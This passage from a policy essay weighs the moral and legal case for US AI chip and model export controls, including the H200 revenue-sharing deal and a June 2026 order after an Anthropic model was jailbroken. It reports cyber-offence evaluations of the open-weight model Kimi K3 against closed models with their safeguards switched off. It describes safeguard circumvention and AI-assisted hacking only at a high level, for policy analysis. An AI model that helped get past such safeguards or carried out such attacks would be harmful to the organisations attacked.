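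When a government bargains over a security rule in the same package as commercial measures such as tariffs and port fees, the rule looks more commercial itself, though the bargaining doesn't prove that the security reasons were a pretext.

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips is worse for the American case. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed exports to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports closed-door testimony to House committees by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang said the administration had proposed 50 per cent; he suggested 15 and eventually accepted 25. He called the demand unusual, but said Nvidia would comply with a properly enacted rule that applied to the whole industry.

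A 25 per cent payment doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. If the H200 is too dangerous to sell, officials shouldn't allow its sale at any price, and if it is safe, they can't justify the charge on security grounds. A defender can coherently answer that danger is a matter of degree, that the H200 is a tolerable risk, that its sale keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and that the Treasury may as well earn something from it. But the figure moved between 50, 15 and 25 per cent in a negotiation with the seller, and none of these figures came from a published assessment of the threat.

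*The LLM Mirage* attributes the drift towards bargaining to the lack of an agreed definition of the harm that controls should prevent. Because officials never specified what would count as turning AI into a weapon, they could relax the rules without showing that anything had changed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or trade.

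The sales have been fairly small. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s, but BigGo Finance reports that both governments restrict the flow. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and had stopped shipping them by November. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, or 14 per cent of the number licensed.

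All this counts more against the controls that American officials have traded away or sold exceptions to than against their refusal to sell China the most advanced chips. A panel applying the 2019 test would probably still find a plausible security purpose behind that refusal, because the test requires so little.

### The moral argument from preventing harm

Plausibility is too low a standard for a moral justification, but the security argument has a moral form that can meet a higher one. If a shopkeeper learns that a customer wants an axe to kill a neighbour, the shopkeeper shouldn't sell it. This doesn't depend on any authority over the customer. For AI, the argument goes:

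1. It is wrong to knowingly help someone do grave harm.
2. Some buyers would use advanced chips or models to do grave harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid.
3. A government can sometimes recognise these buyers when the sellers can't, and it can stop the sale.
4. So it may stop the sale, and sometimes it must.

None of these premises is about sovereignty or territory, so even a junta with no right to rule would be justified in stopping chips from reaching a nerve-agent programme. A company can also use the argument, and a developer does so when it keeps dangerous weights secret.

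The national security argument supports withholding chips from dangerous buyers, but gives no reason to withhold them from harmless ones unless the seller can't tell the two apart. It can also justify some control over a foreign data centre whose operator knowingly helps a weapons programme, because that operator is itself doing wrong. This justification doesn't extend to an operator that rents out chips for a translation model.

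In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known version of this argument, comparing AI chips to the uranium in nuclear weapons. They want governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling, and protect the weights of the most powerful models from theft. They also want AI companies to detect and block malicious users. In their view, every country has an interest in these measures because a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would threaten all of them.

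The comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is useful but imperfect. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while most AI chips do ordinary work such as translating text or recommending videos. Chip controls therefore burden many more innocent people for each dangerous one they stop than uranium controls do.

The argument also covers fewer buyers than the American rules do. Hendrycks and his co-authors aim their non-proliferation measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain a rival like China, they rely mainly on deterrence, under which each power could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate through AI. They do want the United States to compete with China, but wanting to stay ahead is different from having a duty to prevent mass murder. China's government could endorse a rule that keeps chips from terrorists, but not one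 designed to keep China behind.

A hostile army may do more harm than any terrorist group, and a war over Taiwan could kill a great many people. A defender of the wider controls can use this to justify them, but the argument then depends on a judgment about China's intentions, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about the American army. To avoid justifying both sides' controls, the defender has to show that this particular buyer is likely to use the technology for aggression.

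### Four tests for a security control

Anyone who harms innocent people to prevent a greater harm owes them good evidence. Four tests make this demand more precise:

- **Real threat.** Someone has to be both willing and able to use the technology for grave harm.
- **Effectiveness.** The control has to reduce that danger. It achieves nothing if the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere.
- **Least restriction.** The government must not have a milder measure that would work about as well.
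- **Proportion.** The harm prevented has to outweigh the harm done, including to people abroad.

Trade law requires much less. A WTO panel checks only whether a measure is plausible and lets the government decide whether it is necessary. A control could easily pass this review and still fail all four moral tests.

In an emergency, officials can't be certain about any of this, so it would be unfair to condemn them for acting on a reasonable suspicion that turned out to be wrong. But the longer a control lasts, the more evidence they should be able to produce.

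### The order of June 2026

The general threat behind the June order was real. State-sponsored hackers had already used an Anthropic model in 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that a preview of the company's most advanced model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. It is less clear whether the jailbreak made the danger much worse, since other models could reproduce the one exploit the jailbreak had produced in Anthropic's tests.

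**Effectiveness** is doubtful for the same reason. The order also restricted only foreigners, so American criminals could still have used the jailbreak if Anthropic had not switched the models off for everyone.

The order did worst on **least restriction**. Milder measures were possible, since before the order ended Anthropic had built a filter against the technique and officials had exempted vetted organisations. But if Anthropic had already refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, as David Sacks said, officials had at least tried something milder first.

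**Proportion** depends on numbers that nobody has published. If, hypothetically, the outage cost users $500 million and an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion, the order would have to reduce the chance of such an attack by more than 5 percentage points to be worth it. A pause of a few days while experts examined a new jailbreak would have cost much less and would be fairly easy to defend. A pause of eighteen days is harder to defend, particularly as applied to foreign users who had done nothing wrong and might have been using the models to repair their own systems.

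On the public evidence, the order was defensible as a short emergency measure, but the government didn't justify how broad it was or how long it lasted. Secret evidence could change that conclusion, and an independent reviewer with access to that evidence could have told foreign users whether it did.

### How much attackers can get from an open model

The best public evidence on whether withholding a model works appeared three weeks after the order ended. On 23 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

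| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's own code, in 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, a browser component | 0 tasks | About 20 tasks, for the most capable |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts, for the strongest |

Results on the 41 tasks support controls on closed models. The most serious thing an exploit can do is let an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine, and Kimi K3 never achieved this. An attacker without access to the best closed models would have lacked a valuable capability.

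The network test supports the opposite conclusion. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete that attack, and Kimi K3 did it once, with a model that anyone with enough hardware can run. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

That is about the same as the best closed models achieved in a single attempt. Repeated attempts are also cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that a full attempt at a similar simulated attack cost about £65 with a leading model in early 2026. But repeated attempts are likely to be noticed, and a company that detected the first failed attack could stop the next nine. The simulated network was also weakly defended.

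Ten attempts is a tiny sample, so one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The exploit score also has a wide margin of error, because it comes from one set of 41 tasks. On a scale that gives credit for partial exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the best earlier open-weight model scored 24 per cent.

The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. With the safeguards on, ordinary users would get much less help. But the June order was about someone getting past the safeguards, so the comparison gives a rough upper limit on how much help a very successful jailbreak could provide. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

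Kimi K3 came out a month after the order, so its results can't show that officials acted unreasonably in June. They do suggest that withholding a closed model gains a limited amount of time. That time can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, which is a reason to give them access first.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

The chip controls depend on a less direct argument, that restricting computing power will keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. *The LLM Mirage* objects that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese image dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A threshold based on cluster size would miss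 both of these military applications, yet still cover a large cluster used only for translation.

Chinese companies have also built strong models, the best known being DeepSeek-R1, with chips that complied with the American rules. Chatham House attributes this partly to better use of memory and to *synthetic data*, training material generated by other models. It also cites widespread reports of chip smuggling. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could instead rent restricted chips located in other countries, as McQue (2026) explains in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

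These examples show that chip controls don't stop all dangerous AI, but the controls may still limit it. A small targeting model can't plan an attack on a company network, and the most capable general models still take enormous clusters to train. Computing power also limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once. Ten thousand AI hackers might overwhelm a well-defended bank that could handle one. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

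The longer-term effects may work against the United States. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* finds that the controls have significantly hurt China's chip industry, but argues that they also push the Chinese government and companies to invest in technology that Washington can't control. China's restrictions on H200 purchases fit this prediction, since a government desperate for American chips would presumably let its companies buy all they could, though the restrictions may also be a bargaining tactic. The controls also reduce American chip designers' sales.

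*The LLM Mirage* proposes that governments regulate AI systems by what they can do, using regularly updated tests of dangerous abilities. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that such tests are possible. They work better for controlling models than for controlling chips, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Computing power may be a reasonable first filter, as long as officials then check what the buyer is doing and allow harmless projects.

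### Evidence that would settle the question

Several kinds of evidence would show whether these controls prevent harm:

- **What the controlled model adds.** Researchers could give similar teams the same simulated attack, with a closed model for some and the best open-weight model for the others. If both groups did equally well, withholding the closed model would achieve little.
- **How much time the control buys.** British and American testers could repeat the Kimi K3 tests on every major release. If open-weight models matched the closed ones within three months, a control would have to be worth its cost for three months of protection.
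- **What attackers did in June 2026.** The eighteen-day shutdown was an accidental experiment. Anthropic has records of suspected attacks before and after it, and security companies could check whether attackers stopped or switched to other models. Eighteen days is short, so only a large change would be convincing.
- **Who uses the chips.** Inspectors could trace a random sample of restricted chips and compare the number that reached military users before and after the November rule. A fall would support the rule, unless those users had simply switched to Chinese chips.
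- **What refusals cost.** The Commerce Department could publish how many licences it refuses or delays, and for what kinds of work. A rule that mostly held up hospitals and translators would fail the test of proportion even if it also stopped a few weapons designers.

None of this would reveal China's intentions, which matter most for the wider controls. Officials also have good reasons to keep some intelligence secret, but they could show it to a reviewer with security clearance and the power to publish a conclusion. They could also state in advance which findings would lead them to lift a control. That commitment would make it hard for a government to lift the control later in exchange for a share of the revenue.
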